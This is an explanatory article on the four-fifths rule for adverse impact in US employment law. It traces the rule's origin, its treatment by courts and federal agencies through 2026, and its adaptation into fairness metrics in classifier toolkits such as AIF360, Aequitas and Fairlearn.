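# The four-fifths rule as a test for group disparities in classifier outputs

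## What the four-fifths rule says and how it is calculated

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb from United States employment law for spotting hiring tests, interviews and other selection procedures that favour one demographic group over another. An investigator calculates the share of applicants in each group who succeed. If one group's share is below 80 percent of the most successful group's share, federal agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially different selection rate that disadvantages members of a race, sex or ethnic group. Four agencies issued the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination. Software developers later adopted the rule as a test for classifiers, programs that sort people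 or things into categories such as "interview" and "reject".

### The calculation

A group's selection rate is the number of people selected from the group divided by the number who applied. The group with the highest rate is the reference group. Another group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the reference group's, and a ratio below 0.80 is a flag. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) sets out these steps with the example of an employer who hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The rates are 60 and 30 percent, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.50, well below 0.80.

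With more than two groups, each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate. The agencies also give an example with hiring rates of 60 percent for whites, 51 percent for Black applicants, 48 percent for Hispanics and 45 percent for American Indians. The impact ratios are 0.85 for Black applicants, 0.80 for Hispanics and 0.75 for American Indians. The rule flags only the ratio for American Indians, because a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes.

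The calculation ignores how many people each rate is based on. Raghavan and Kim illustrate this in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* with two employers, one with 200 applicants and one with 20, that both hire 30 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women who apply.

| | Large employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 30 of 100 | 3 of 10 |
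| Women hired | 20 of 100 | 2 of 10 |
| Impact ratio | 0.67, against women | 0.67, against women |
| Hires if one job goes to a woman instead of a man | 29 men, 21 women | 2 men, 3 women |
| New impact ratio | 0.72, against women | 0.67, against men |

At the small employer, changing one hiring decision turns a flagged disparity against women into an equally large one against men. The large employer would have to give three jobs to women instead of men before the ratio rose above 0.80, and six before women had the higher hiring rate. The impact ratio measures effect size, which is how far apart two rates are. It does not measure statistical significance, which concerns how easily chance alone could have produced a gap of that size.

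The counts also leave room for judgement. The EEOC's answers define an applicant as anyone who has shown an interest in being considered, on a form or orally depending on the employer's practice. The calculation does not count anyone who withdraws voluntarily. Two employers who treat people identically could therefore arrive at different ratios. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) concludes that the rule has intuitive appeal but contains many ambiguities in both its definition and its use.

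### The wording of the regulation

The text of the four-fifths rule is one dense paragraph at section 1607.4(D) of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations (EEOC, 2024). The first sentence states the familiar threshold, and most of the paragraph consists of exceptions. In 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the rule, for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

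That opening sentence compares each group's rate with that of "the group with the highest rate", so the group used as the denominator can change from one employer or year to the next. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that the version in the classifier literature always uses the majority group's rate as the denominator, which gives a different result whenever a minority group has the highest rate.

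Employers compare selection rates between men and women and, separately, among racial and ethnic groups. The agencies did not ask for comparisons of combined groups such as Black women, because they considered a neutral procedure without adverse impact by race or by sex unlikely to have one on a subgroup. Such a procedure can still have an adverse impact on a subgroup, however. If four groups of applicants are equally large, and an employer selects 20 percent of white men, 40 percent of white women, 40 percent of Black men and 20 percent of Black women, then men, women, white applicants and Black applicants all have a selection rate of 30 percent. The ratios for sex and race are both 1.00, although Black women are selected at half the rate of white women. The EEOC added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup could suggest discrimination. It also excused employers from calculating ratios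 for very small groups, generally those below 2 percent of the local labour force or of the applicants.

The agencies will "generally" treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and will "generally" not treat a ratio above it as such evidence. The rest of the rule's paragraph sets out when they may depart from either presumption.

Smaller differences can still amount to adverse impact if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The EEOC illustrated this with a bar on applicants who have an arrest record. Suppose national figures show that the bar disqualifies 10 percent of Hispanics and 4 percent of non-Hispanic whites. The selection rates are 90 and 96 percent, so the impact ratio is about 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold, yet Hispanics are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. Because the sample is so large and the difference is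 significant in practice, the agencies would find adverse impact. When nearly everyone passes, any ratio of selection rates can miss a large difference in rejection rates. If the reference group's selection rate is 96 percent, another group's rate must fall below 76.8 percent before the rule flags it, and at that point its members are rejected almost six times as often.

Smaller differences can also count as adverse impact where the employer's own actions have disproportionately discouraged applicants from one group. People in that group who expect a refusal and never apply are not counted in the denominator of its selection rate. In the preamble to the Uniform Guidelines, in the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978), the agencies worried that applying the rule mechanically would let such an employer escape scrutiny because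 of its own discrimination.

Conversely, a ratio below 0.80 may not amount to adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and the difference is not statistically significant. It also may not if a special recruiting drive has brought in an atypical pool of minority or female candidates. An employer who recruits widely may attract more applicants who do not meet the requirements, and rejecting them lowers the group's selection rate.

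When the figures suggest adverse impact but the numbers are "too small to be reliable", the agencies may consider the procedure's results over a longer period, or its results elsewhere when used in the same manner in similar circumstances. This is sensible for the employer with 20 applicants, since several years of hiring, or the records of other firms using the same test, can add to the small number of people in one hiring round. If an employer has kept no data and has fewer members of a group in a job than the labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

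### Where the 80 percent came from

The 80 percent figure is older than the Uniform Guidelines. Thomas (2009), in *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule*, traces it to 1971 and the Technical Advisory Committee on Testing, a panel of 32 professionals that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled. Thomas writes that the commission's guidelines, published in October 1972, were the first government document to mention an 80 percent rule for this purpose.

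California's 1972 guidelines used the 80 percent line differently from the later federal rule. A difference in rejection rates could count as an adverse effect only if it was statistically significant at the conventional .05 level, so an acceptance rate below 80 percent of the other group's rate was not enough on its own. A rate of at least 80 percent ruled out an adverse effect even when the difference was significant, because the line was meant to excuse differences too small to matter.

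The EEOC and its partner agencies chose a ratio over a significance test as the basic standard. Some employers and professionals had asked for a significance test, but the agencies refused because the great majority of employers do not hire or promote enough people in most jobs for it to be the main tool. A year later, they explained that in a small sample, even a large real difference will probably fail to reach significance. That is correct, but small samples also make the impact ratio unstable, for example when an employer makes only five hires. The ratio can therefore reveal large gaps in small workforces, but some of those gaps will be due to chance.

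Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, give another reason for the California committee's choice, which is that many of the people who had to enforce the rules might not have been able to do statistical testing. This is slightly at odds with the significance test in the 1972 text, though it fits what the federal agencies later did. They add that the rule went into the Uniform Guidelines without any formal psychometric analysis or simulation. Ease of use favors a simple threshold but doesn't justify choosing 80 percent over 75 or 85.

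### What a flag was for

A flag for adverse impact determined whether an employer had to validate a selection procedure, that is, show that it was related to the job. One way is to show statistically that people with higher scores perform better at work. Another is to show that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. Under section 1607.3(A), as published by the EEOC, a procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or can justify it in another lawful way. The Uniform Guidelines do not require validation when there is no adverse impact. The employer could also avoid validation by replacing the procedure with a lawful one that had no adverse impact.

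Validation is complex and costly, and Raghavan and Kim note that this gave employers strong incentives to avoid triggering the requirement. The difference between a ratio of 0.79 and one of 0.81 could matter a great deal. The agencies nonetheless described the rule as only a practical device for keeping their attention on serious discrepancies. The EEOC said the rule did not mean tolerating up to 20 percent discrimination. A ratio supports an initial inference and a request for more information, and unlawful discrimination may be present whatever the ratio is. An impact ratio below 0.80 is therefore not the same as disparate impact, the legal theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, and courts have not treated the ratio as decisive.

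Under the Uniform Guidelines, the agencies normally began with the whole selection process for a job, from application form to final interview. They usually examined its parts only if the whole process had adverse impact. A program that screens résumés before a recruiter reads them would be one such part, so an investigator would ordinarily start with the ratio for the whole process rather than the ratio for the program alone.

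The EEOC's 1979 answers include a check for small numbers. For example, if an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, the selection rates are 20 and 15 percent, and the impact ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black rate would have been 20 percent and the white rate 18.75 percent. The agencies wrote that when changing one hire would give the disadvantaged group the higher rate, it is generally inappropriate to require evidence of validity or take enforcement action. They made an exception for a lower rate that persists over time and forms a pattern.

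The one-person check removes a flag only if the swap reverses which group has the higher selection rate. Lifting the ratio above 0.80 is not enough. For example, an employer who hires 12 of 40 men and 9 of 40 women has a ratio of 0.75. Moving one job from a man to a woman gives 11 and 10 hires and a ratio of 0.91, but men still have the higher rate, so the check does not remove the flag. A flag that remains after the swap is not necessarily statistically significant, because the check does not calculate a probability.

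### Scores, cutoffs and errors

The same arithmetic applies when a classifier does the selecting. A typical screening program gives each applicant a score for how well they match its criteria, and the employer sets a cutoff. If the cutoff is 70 out of 100, an applicant who scores 74 gets a favourable decision, such as a recommendation for interview, and an applicant who scores 66 does not. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who score above the cutoff. The problem is older than such software. In 1978 the EEOC and its partners warned that a cutoff score on a test might have an adverse impact, and employers had to justify the cutoff if it did.

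A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the property the classifier is meant to predict, such as being qualified for the job. Base rates can differ between groups, but the impact ratio does not include them. It depends only on the decisions made about each group, so an employer can calculate it without knowing whether those decisions were correct.

Sampling error is the difference, due to chance, between the rate in a limited sample and the underlying rate, which is the rate the same procedure would produce over a very large number of similar applicants. It can cause a false flag or a missed flag. Suppose a procedure's underlying rate is 25 percent for both men and women. If the small employer happens to hire 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio of 0.67 is a false flag. Now suppose the underlying rates are 30 percent for men and 20 percent for women, but this year the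 employer hires 3 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The observed ratio is 1.00, which is a missed flag. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors, and *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, an early study of the rule, contains a model for computing the exact probability of each.

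## How courts and agencies have treated the rule

A disparate impact lawsuit has three steps, and an impact ratio is relevant only to the first. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), interpreting Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on job discrimination. Duke Power had required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test, neither of which had much to do with the jobs. Congress added the claim to the text of Title VII in 1991.

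The Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the steps in a disparate-impact case. First, the worker must prove that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if the worker shows that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

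The ratio doesn't identify the practice that caused a gap or show whether that practice is justified. An employer with a ratio of 0.50 can therefore still win at the second step by justifying the practice.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how much a low ratio helps a plaintiff's case. New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams for promotion to captain and lieutenant in its fire department.

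| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain exam, passed | 16 of 25 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Impact ratio | reference group | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Lieutenant exam, passed | 25 of 43 | 6 of 19 | 3 of 15 |
| Impact ratio | reference group | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit from the minority candidates. The firefighters who had done well then sued the city and won. The Supreme Court accepted that ratios this far below 0.80 would have been enough for the first step. But it found that the exams were job related and that the city had no strong evidence of an equally valid alternative, so the city had little reason to expect to lose such a lawsuit. The Court held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was itself unlawful discrimination.

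The first step also concerns a particular practice, while the Uniform Guidelines told agencies to start with the whole selection process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test as the first hurdle for promotion to supervisor. Of the 259 white candidates, 206 passed, compared with 26 of the 48 Black candidates, so the Black pass rate was 0.68 times the white pass rate. The state then promoted 11 of the Black candidates and 35 of the white ones, which gave Black candidates the higher promotion rate, 23 percent compared with 14 percent. The Court held that the Black candidates who had failed the test could still sue over it. An employer therefore cannot use a balanced final result to defend a screening program that rejects one group disproportionately at the start.

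### A rule of thumb in court

The Supreme Court gave courts some reason to take the four-fifths rule seriously when it said in *Griggs* that the EEOC's earlier guidelines on testing deserved great deference. But Congress never gave the EEOC the power to issue binding rules on what counts as discrimination under Title VII. In *Clady v. County of Los Angeles* (1985), a case about hiring firefighters, the federal appeals court for the western states held that the Uniform Guidelines lack the force of law. It also observed that courts had not agreed on any mathematical threshold for a substantial disparity.

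The Supreme Court's best-known comment on the four-fifths rule, in a footnote to *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), is that it "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". Justice O'Connor, writing for four justices, also noted that critics had attacked the rule on technical grounds. Clara Watson, a Black employee of a Texas bank, had applied for four promotions and lost each to a white applicant. The bank's supervisors chose by their own judgement, and the Court held that workers can challenge such subjective decisions for their disparate impact. O'Connor declined to replace the four-fifths rule with another number. She wrote that the statistics had to be strong enough to suggest that the practice had caused the loss of jobs or promotions, and that judges would decide this case by case.

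Many courts turned to significance tests instead. In *Stagi v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (2010), women at Amtrak challenged a requirement that union employees spend a year in their current post before moving to certain other posts. The appeals court in Philadelphia revived their claim and was not persuaded that a plaintiff must satisfy the four-fifths rule to get past the first step of a case.

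*Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) concerned the police department's annual drug tests of officers' hair. Over eight years, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, as were 30 of 10,835 tests on white officers and cadets. The pass rates were 98.7 and 99.7 percent, so the impact ratio was 0.99. But Black officers and cadets tested positive almost five times as often, and officers who tested positive could lose their jobs. The difference between the two groups' rates is more than seven standard deviations from zero, far above the two or three that courts usually look for, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

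The federal appeals court in Boston held that the officers had proved the first step and that the four-fifths rule did not defeat their claim. The city had correctly objected that in a large enough sample even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. But a difference that ends careers is hard to call trivial, and the later steps still protect an employer with a good reason for its practice. When the case came back in 2016, the same court agreed with the city that the hair test was job related. It sent the case back to the trial court on the third step, because a jury could find that following up positive hair tests with random urine tests would have served the department just as well.

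### Ratios above and below the line

An employer that adjusts a test to meet the four-fifths rule can still lose a discrimination suit. In *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005), the city lowered the cutoff on a written test for police lieutenants from 70 to 66 so that the pass rates would satisfy the rule. Black sergeants who failed the test sued, and the appeals court upheld a ruling in their favour. It relied on significance tests that showed a disparity even with the lower cutoff. The city also had no evidence that a score of 66 separated people who could do the job from people who couldn't.

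In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), by contrast, the appeals court in New York found no disparate impact from a written test for promotion to police sergeant, even though the difference in pass rates was statistically significant, at 2.68 standard deviations. The pass rates were 455 of 508 for white officers and 50 of 64 for Black officers, a ratio of 0.87. The difference was too small, in the court's view, and would not have been significant if two more Black officers had passed. The court gave the four-fifths rule some weight as a measure of how much a gap matters in practice, which is close to how California's committee intended it to be used in 1972.

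Courts have also rejected low ratios that rested on too few people. In *Fudge v. City of Providence Fire Department* (1985), Black applicants challenged a written test for firefighters. The appeals court held that a ratio below four-fifths was not sufficient evidence in a small sample, and that the plaintiffs needed a statistical test to rule out chance. Other appeals courts reached similar results in *Frazier v. Garrison Independent School District* (1993) and *Mems v. City of St. Paul* (2000). In *Mems*, only a handful of Black firefighters had taken the promotion exams. The Uniform Guidelines contain an exception for small numbers, so these decisions depart more from the 80 percent threshold than from the Guidelines as a whole.

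This approach disadvantages workers at small employers, where a significance test will miss most real differences. A plaintiff there needs several years of records or other kinds of evidence.

### The 2023 guidance on software

The EEOC applied the same view to algorithms in May 2023, in *Select Issues*. This nonbinding set of questions and answers for employers covered tools such as résumé scanners, chatbots that interview candidates and software that scores video interviews.

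The EEOC explained the calculation by applying its 1979 hiring example to a personality test scored by an algorithm. It then warned employers against relying on the result, because courts had found the rule inappropriate where it was not a reasonable substitute for a test of statistical significance. The agency therefore might not accept a ratio above 0.80 as proof that a tool was lawful.

Employers usually buy such tools, and the EEOC advised them to ask the vendor what it had done to check for unequal selection rates, and whether it had used the four-fifths rule or a significance test. An employer could still be liable if the vendor's assurances were wrong, so a vendor's statement that its product passes the four-fifths rule would have offered little protection.

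The EEOC took the guidance off its website in January 2025, days after the change of administration. The removal did not change Title VII or the decisions the guidance summarised, but employers lost the agency's only detailed statement on how the rule applies to software.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. According to the Justice Department, the order rejected disparate impact liability insofar as it creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. A low impact ratio has never created a presumption that strong in court, as *Ricci* and the small-sample cases show. The criticism better describes the pressure employers feel to avoid legal defense costs.

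The EEOC then told its field offices, in a memorandum of 15 September 2025, to close all charges that alleged only disparate impact by the end of that month, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). It sent the people who had filed those charges letters allowing them to sue on their own. One of them sued the EEOC in October for dropping her case. Seyfarth also notes that the agency eliminated the posts of many of its statisticians and labour economists, whom it would need to build a statistical case about a hiring algorithm.

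The broadest attack came on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that Title VII's disparate impact provisions were unconstitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. It also concluded that the Uniform Guidelines adopted an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, had requested the opinion.

The Office's argument begins with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which forbids the government to discriminate by race. The Office reasons that the government also may not push private employers to discriminate. An employer who faces liability for unequal results has a motive to adjust them by race, and New Haven's discarded exams are the leading example. The Office adds that almost every employer faces this pressure, because nearly every job qualification affects some protected group more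 than another.

The Office then borrows from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act to situations that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. It reads Title VII in the same way, so that unequal results become a means of detecting hidden intent instead of a wrong in themselves. This reading saves the statute but makes each step of a case harder for the worker:

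- The worker must show that the challenged practice itself caused the gap, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The employer need only show that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumptively job related.
- Any alternative the worker proposes must be equally effective for the employer, taking account of cost and other burdens.

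The Guidelines' validation rules fail under this reading because they require employers to show far more than a rational purpose. The Office counts 34 essential items of documentation for a study that links test scores to job performance, and 19 for one that shows that a test samples the work.

The second step is the weakest part of the argument. Title VII requires "business necessity", and a practice can be convenient or helpful without being necessary in any ordinary sense. *Griggs* also counts against the Office's argument, because the Supreme Court imposed liability there even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office replies that Duke Power's history of segregated jobs made intent a serious possibility. The constitutional concern is better founded. Justice Scalia raised it in *Ricci*, and the Court has never settled it.

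One of the Office's main objections is that virtually every practice has some adverse impact on some group, so the duty to validate falls on nearly everyone. The opinion doesn't discuss the four-fifths rule, but the rule weakens this objection because its 0.80 threshold is meant to have agencies generally leave smaller gaps alone. The objection is stronger for an employer that must compare many groups, since each extra comparison is another chance of a low ratio.

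Former EEOC leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The EEOC also withdrew its affirmative action guidance on 30 June. EEO Leaders, a group of former officials that includes five former commissioners, argued that the Supreme Court had not overturned its decisions on affirmative action plans and that employers who adopt such plans would now face more legal risk, FindLaw reports. Employers face a similar risk with disparate impact, because judges don't have to follow the Office of Legal Counsel. An employer that stops checking its hiring tests because of the opinion could still lose to a private plaintiff.

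### The pending rescission and what it would leave

On 24 June, two weeks after the opinion, the White House office that reviews regulations renewed the Uniform Guidelines' record-keeping requirements without change until 30 June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). In July, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for hiring federal employees, removed the Guidelines from its own regulations but kept its requirements that hiring methods be job related and based on sound job analysis. The change took effect on 31 July and had limited practical effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

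Constangy's *The Big Ten* reports that the EEOC's regulatory agenda that summer listed a final rule to rescind the Guidelines and a separate proposal to end their record-keeping requirements. The National Law Review cautioned that an agenda only shows what an agency intends to do. By October, according to Law360, the rescission had gone to the White House for review. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that a final rescission had been published. On 29 October, the EEOC revoked its separate guidance on the use of arrest and conviction records in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*.

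A final rescission would remove only the EEOC's copy of the four-fifths rule. The four agencies that issued the Guidelines in 1978 each adopted them separately, so the EEOC can't repeal the text for the others. Each must act for itself, as the personnel office did. No agency can repeal Title VII, so the three steps would remain in the statute and workers could still bring disparate impact claims in federal court. Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive to Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* says the EEOC's retreat is likely to cause a surge in these private suits.

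Losing the rule would probably affect courts least, because they already treat it as only a rule of thumb and have their own precedents on statistical evidence. Employers would lose a published guide to when federal agencies are likely to question them.

Employers also have a reason to keep calculating the ratio. According to Ogletree Deakins, federal agencies have indicated that statistics once used to support disparate impact claims may now serve as evidence of intentional discrimination. An employer that knows its screening program rejects one group far more often than others, and keeps using it without a reason, gives a plaintiff evidence under either theory.

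California, where the rule began, adopted the Uniform Guidelines by reference in its fair employment regulations, so the rule could remain in state law after its federal repeal. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use artificial intelligence that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and New York City requires audits that report impact ratios for some hiring software. Epstein Becker Green calls the result a regulatory patchwork for employers that operate in several states.

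### The Supreme Court case

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*. The case is about schools and the Constitution, not employment or Title VII. A Maryland parents' group says the county designed its admissions policy for four selective middle schools to disadvantage Asian Americans. Pupils qualify for a lottery through standardised tests, but those from more affluent schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need higher scores (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026).

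The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils made up a larger share of admitted pupils than of applicants. The question for the Supreme Court is whether a plaintiff who challenges a neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory must show that the group suffered "an aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool", as quoted by PRRAC (2026), a civil rights research organisation.

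The lower courts compared a group's share of those admitted with its share of applicants. Dividing the first share by the second gives the same number as dividing the group's selection rate by the rate for all applicants. The four-fifths rule instead divides by the highest group's rate, so it can flag a group that is overrepresented among those admitted. Suppose one group makes up 30 percent of applicants and 36 percent of those admitted, while another makes up 10 percent of applicants and 16 percent of those admitted. The first group's selection rate is 1.2 times the overall rate and the second's is 1.6 times, so the first group's impact ratio is 0.75, below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

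The parents argue that other evidence of intent should count even when a group does well overall. If they win, plaintiffs in such cases could proceed without showing a group-wide disparity, although a lower court could still uphold the county's policy afterwards, as PRRAC notes. Their win would not change the first step of a Title VII case, which Congress wrote into the statute. But the justices could go beyond the question before them, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that their decision could affect disparate impact law in employment.

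## How the rule became a metric for classifiers

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) turned the four-fifths rule into a formula for data sets. The paper appeared at a data mining conference in 2015. Other researchers had already studied the rule as one of a larger family of discrimination measures, but Watkins and colleagues trace the version in today's fairness software to this paper.

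The formula applies to a table with one row per person. Each row holds a protected attribute such as sex, other attributes such as test scores, and a yes-or-no outcome such as whether to hire. The data set has disparate impact, by this definition, if

(share of the minority group with a yes) ÷ (share of the majority group with a yes) ≤ 0.8

The left side is an impact ratio with the majority as the reference group. If there are several minority groups, the formula compares each with the majority separately.

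Feldman and colleagues noted that an employer can defend unequal results as a business necessity, and acknowledged in a footnote that their definition ignores statistical significance. But elsewhere in the paper they called data sets with a ratio of at least 0.8 "legal", even though meeting that threshold does not guarantee legality.

### Predicting a person's group

They also restated the impact ratio as a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a yes suggests that an applicant belongs to the majority when someone has to guess the applicant's group from the decision alone. The likelihood ratio is the majority's selection rate divided by the minority's. This is the inverse of the impact ratio, so an impact ratio below 0.8 becomes a likelihood ratio above 1.25. In the EEOC's example, where an employer hires 60 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants, the likelihood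 ratio is 2.

If people's group can be predicted from the decisions, it can also be predicted from the data used to make them. An auditor can therefore test the data without seeing the employer's algorithm, which may be a trade secret. The auditor trains a classifier to predict each person's group from their other attributes and measures its success by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two groups. This rate is 0 for a perfect predictor and 0.5 for a coin toss.

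The link to the four-fifths rule takes a little algebra:

1. Guess "majority" for everyone with a yes and "minority" for everyone with a no. The wrong guesses are the majority members with a no and the minority members with a yes.
2. The balanced error rate is then (1 − majority selection rate + minority selection rate) ÷ 2.
3. When the impact ratio is exactly 0.8, the majority's selection rate is 1.25 times the minority's. Substituting this into the formula gives a balanced error rate of 1/2 − β/8, where β is the minority's selection rate.

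If β is 40 percent, the critical balanced error rate is 0.45. When even the best predictor of group membership has a higher rate, Feldman and colleagues certify that no algorithm using those data will have disparate impact.

That guarantee fails for algorithms that select fewer people. Suppose the best predictor has a balanced error rate of 0.46, so the data set passes. An employer could still use the same data to select 8 percent of the majority and 4 percent of the minority, an impact ratio of 0.50. Guessing people's group from those decisions gives a balanced error rate of 0.48, which is consistent with the certificate because it is above 0.46. The balanced error rate depends on the difference between the selection rates, and when both rates are low, a small difference can produce a very low ratio. Feldman and colleagues saw part of this problem, warning that their bound becomes uninformative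 as β approaches zero and that a company could hide discrimination by lowering β.

For data that fail the test, they proposed a repair that changes the attributes until the groups look alike. People with the same rank within their own group get the same new value. In their invented example, a man who scored 500 on a test and a woman who scored 750 are both at the 95th percentile for their sex, so each receives 625.

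Repair reduced accuracy by widely varying amounts. Accuracy here means one minus the balanced error rate for the outcome the classifier was meant to predict. Full repair lowered it from about 74 to 72 percent on a data set of American incomes, but from about 72 to 50 percent, no better than chance, on a set of German credit records.

### What the translation changed

Watkins and colleagues set the 1978 text beside the formula and reconstruct the changes needed to get from one to the other:

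1. The agencies disappear, and a low ratio goes from being evidence of disparate impact to being its definition. Watkins and colleagues consider this an error, because it skips the rest of the legal inquiry.
2. "Selection" for a job becomes any favourable outcome, such as a loan. They accept this as a generalisation, provided everyone agrees which outcome is the good one.
3. Race, sex or ethnic group becomes an attribute with two values. They object that this merges groups the law would compare separately.
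4. The majority group replaces the group with the highest rate as the reference group, which they also consider an error.
5. The formula is now ready for any data set, and whoever is in the data set becomes the relevant population.

The last change removes the choice of comparison population, which can decide a lawsuit. Watkins and colleagues give the example of women applying to be firefighters in Brooklyn. An analyst could compare the firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. The formula also leaves out the employer's defence and any evidence that a particular practice caused the gap.

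Merging groups can hide differences among them. When Feldman and colleagues tested their method on the firefighter exams from *Ricci*, they combined the Black and Hispanic candidates into one non-white group. On the lieutenant exam, the impact ratio was 0.54 for Black candidates, 0.34 for Hispanic candidates, and 0.46 for the combined group.

The change of reference group can reverse a result. Suppose white applicants are the majority but Asian applicants have the highest selection rate:

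| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 65% | 45% |
| Ratio to the highest rate | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Ratio to the majority's rate | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.90 |

The 1978 rule flags the ratios for white and Black applicants, while Feldman and colleagues' formula flags none. Some software adds an upper limit of 1.25, which flags the ratio for Asian applicants but not the one for Black applicants, who have the lowest selection rate. Watkins and colleagues suggest dividing the lowest rate by the highest, which restores the original comparison. They also want researchers to stop calling the result "disparate impact", because the name suggests a legal conclusion that the arithmetic cannot support.

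Most of this criticism is right, but the claim that the metric is irrelevant to a legal finding goes too far, since a very low ratio can be enough for the first step of a case, as in *Ricci*. Feldman and colleagues had also mentioned some of the missing conditions in a footnote, but a developer who copies only their formula into a program leaves those conditions out.

### How software applies the threshold

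By February 2022, six of the seven fairness toolkits that Watkins and colleagues surveyed suggested an 80 percent threshold. Some of these toolkits were for uses unrelated to hiring, including a commercial product that monitors mortgage lending by county. The four open-source packages in the survey had more than 600,000 downloads between them.

*AI Fairness 360* (2018) introduced IBM's AIF360, a package with more than 71 metrics for detecting bias. Another package, Aequitas, produces audit reports, which its guide *Understanding Output* explains. The hiring-software company pymetrics made audit-AI, and Microsoft researchers developed Fairlearn, whose current guide to metrics is *Common fairness metrics*. *fairmodels* (Wiśniewski and Biecek, 2021) describes a later package for the R programming language.

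| Software | Reference group | Threshold | Uncertainty and small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | A group the user names as privileged | None in the function, 0.8 in a tutorial | None in the function |
| Aequitas | The largest group, unless the user changes it | 0.8 to 1.25 | Optional significance test that does not affect the verdict; minimum group size for charts only |
| fairmodels | A group the user names as privileged | 0.8 to 1.25 by default | None in the verdict |
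| audit-AI | The group with the highest rate | 0.80 | None in the 0.80 check |
| Fairlearn | The group with the highest rate | None | Optional confidence intervals and group counts; no minimum |

The threshold in AIF360 comes from the examples its developers chose. In the tutorial on medical spending, they train a model to predict which patients will need a lot of care, and state that fair predictions typically have a ratio of at least 0.8 in either direction, although the decision has nothing to do with employment. Fairlearn doesn't provide a threshold, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for one there and then took the 80 percent from AIF360.

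Aequitas and fairmodels also apply the 0.8 threshold to measures of error, which the 1978 rule did not cover. One is the false positive rate, the share of people without the predicted property whom the classifier labels as having it. In fairmodels, Wiśniewski and Biecek apply 0.8 by default to selection rates, overall accuracy and three other metrics. They acknowledge that the original rule has caveats about sample size, but call it a good guideline. The program's message that a model "passes 4/5 metrics" refers to four of these five metrics, not to the four-fifths rule.

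A single threshold doesn't suit quantities as different as accuracy and false positive rate. If a classifier is right about 95 percent of men and 77 percent of women, the ratio of the two accuracies is 0.81 and the model passes, even though it makes mistakes about women more than four times as often. If the false positive rates are 1 percent for men and 2 percent for women, the ratio is 0.5 and the model fails, even though the rates differ by only one percentage point. The Uniform Guidelines provide no basis for either result.

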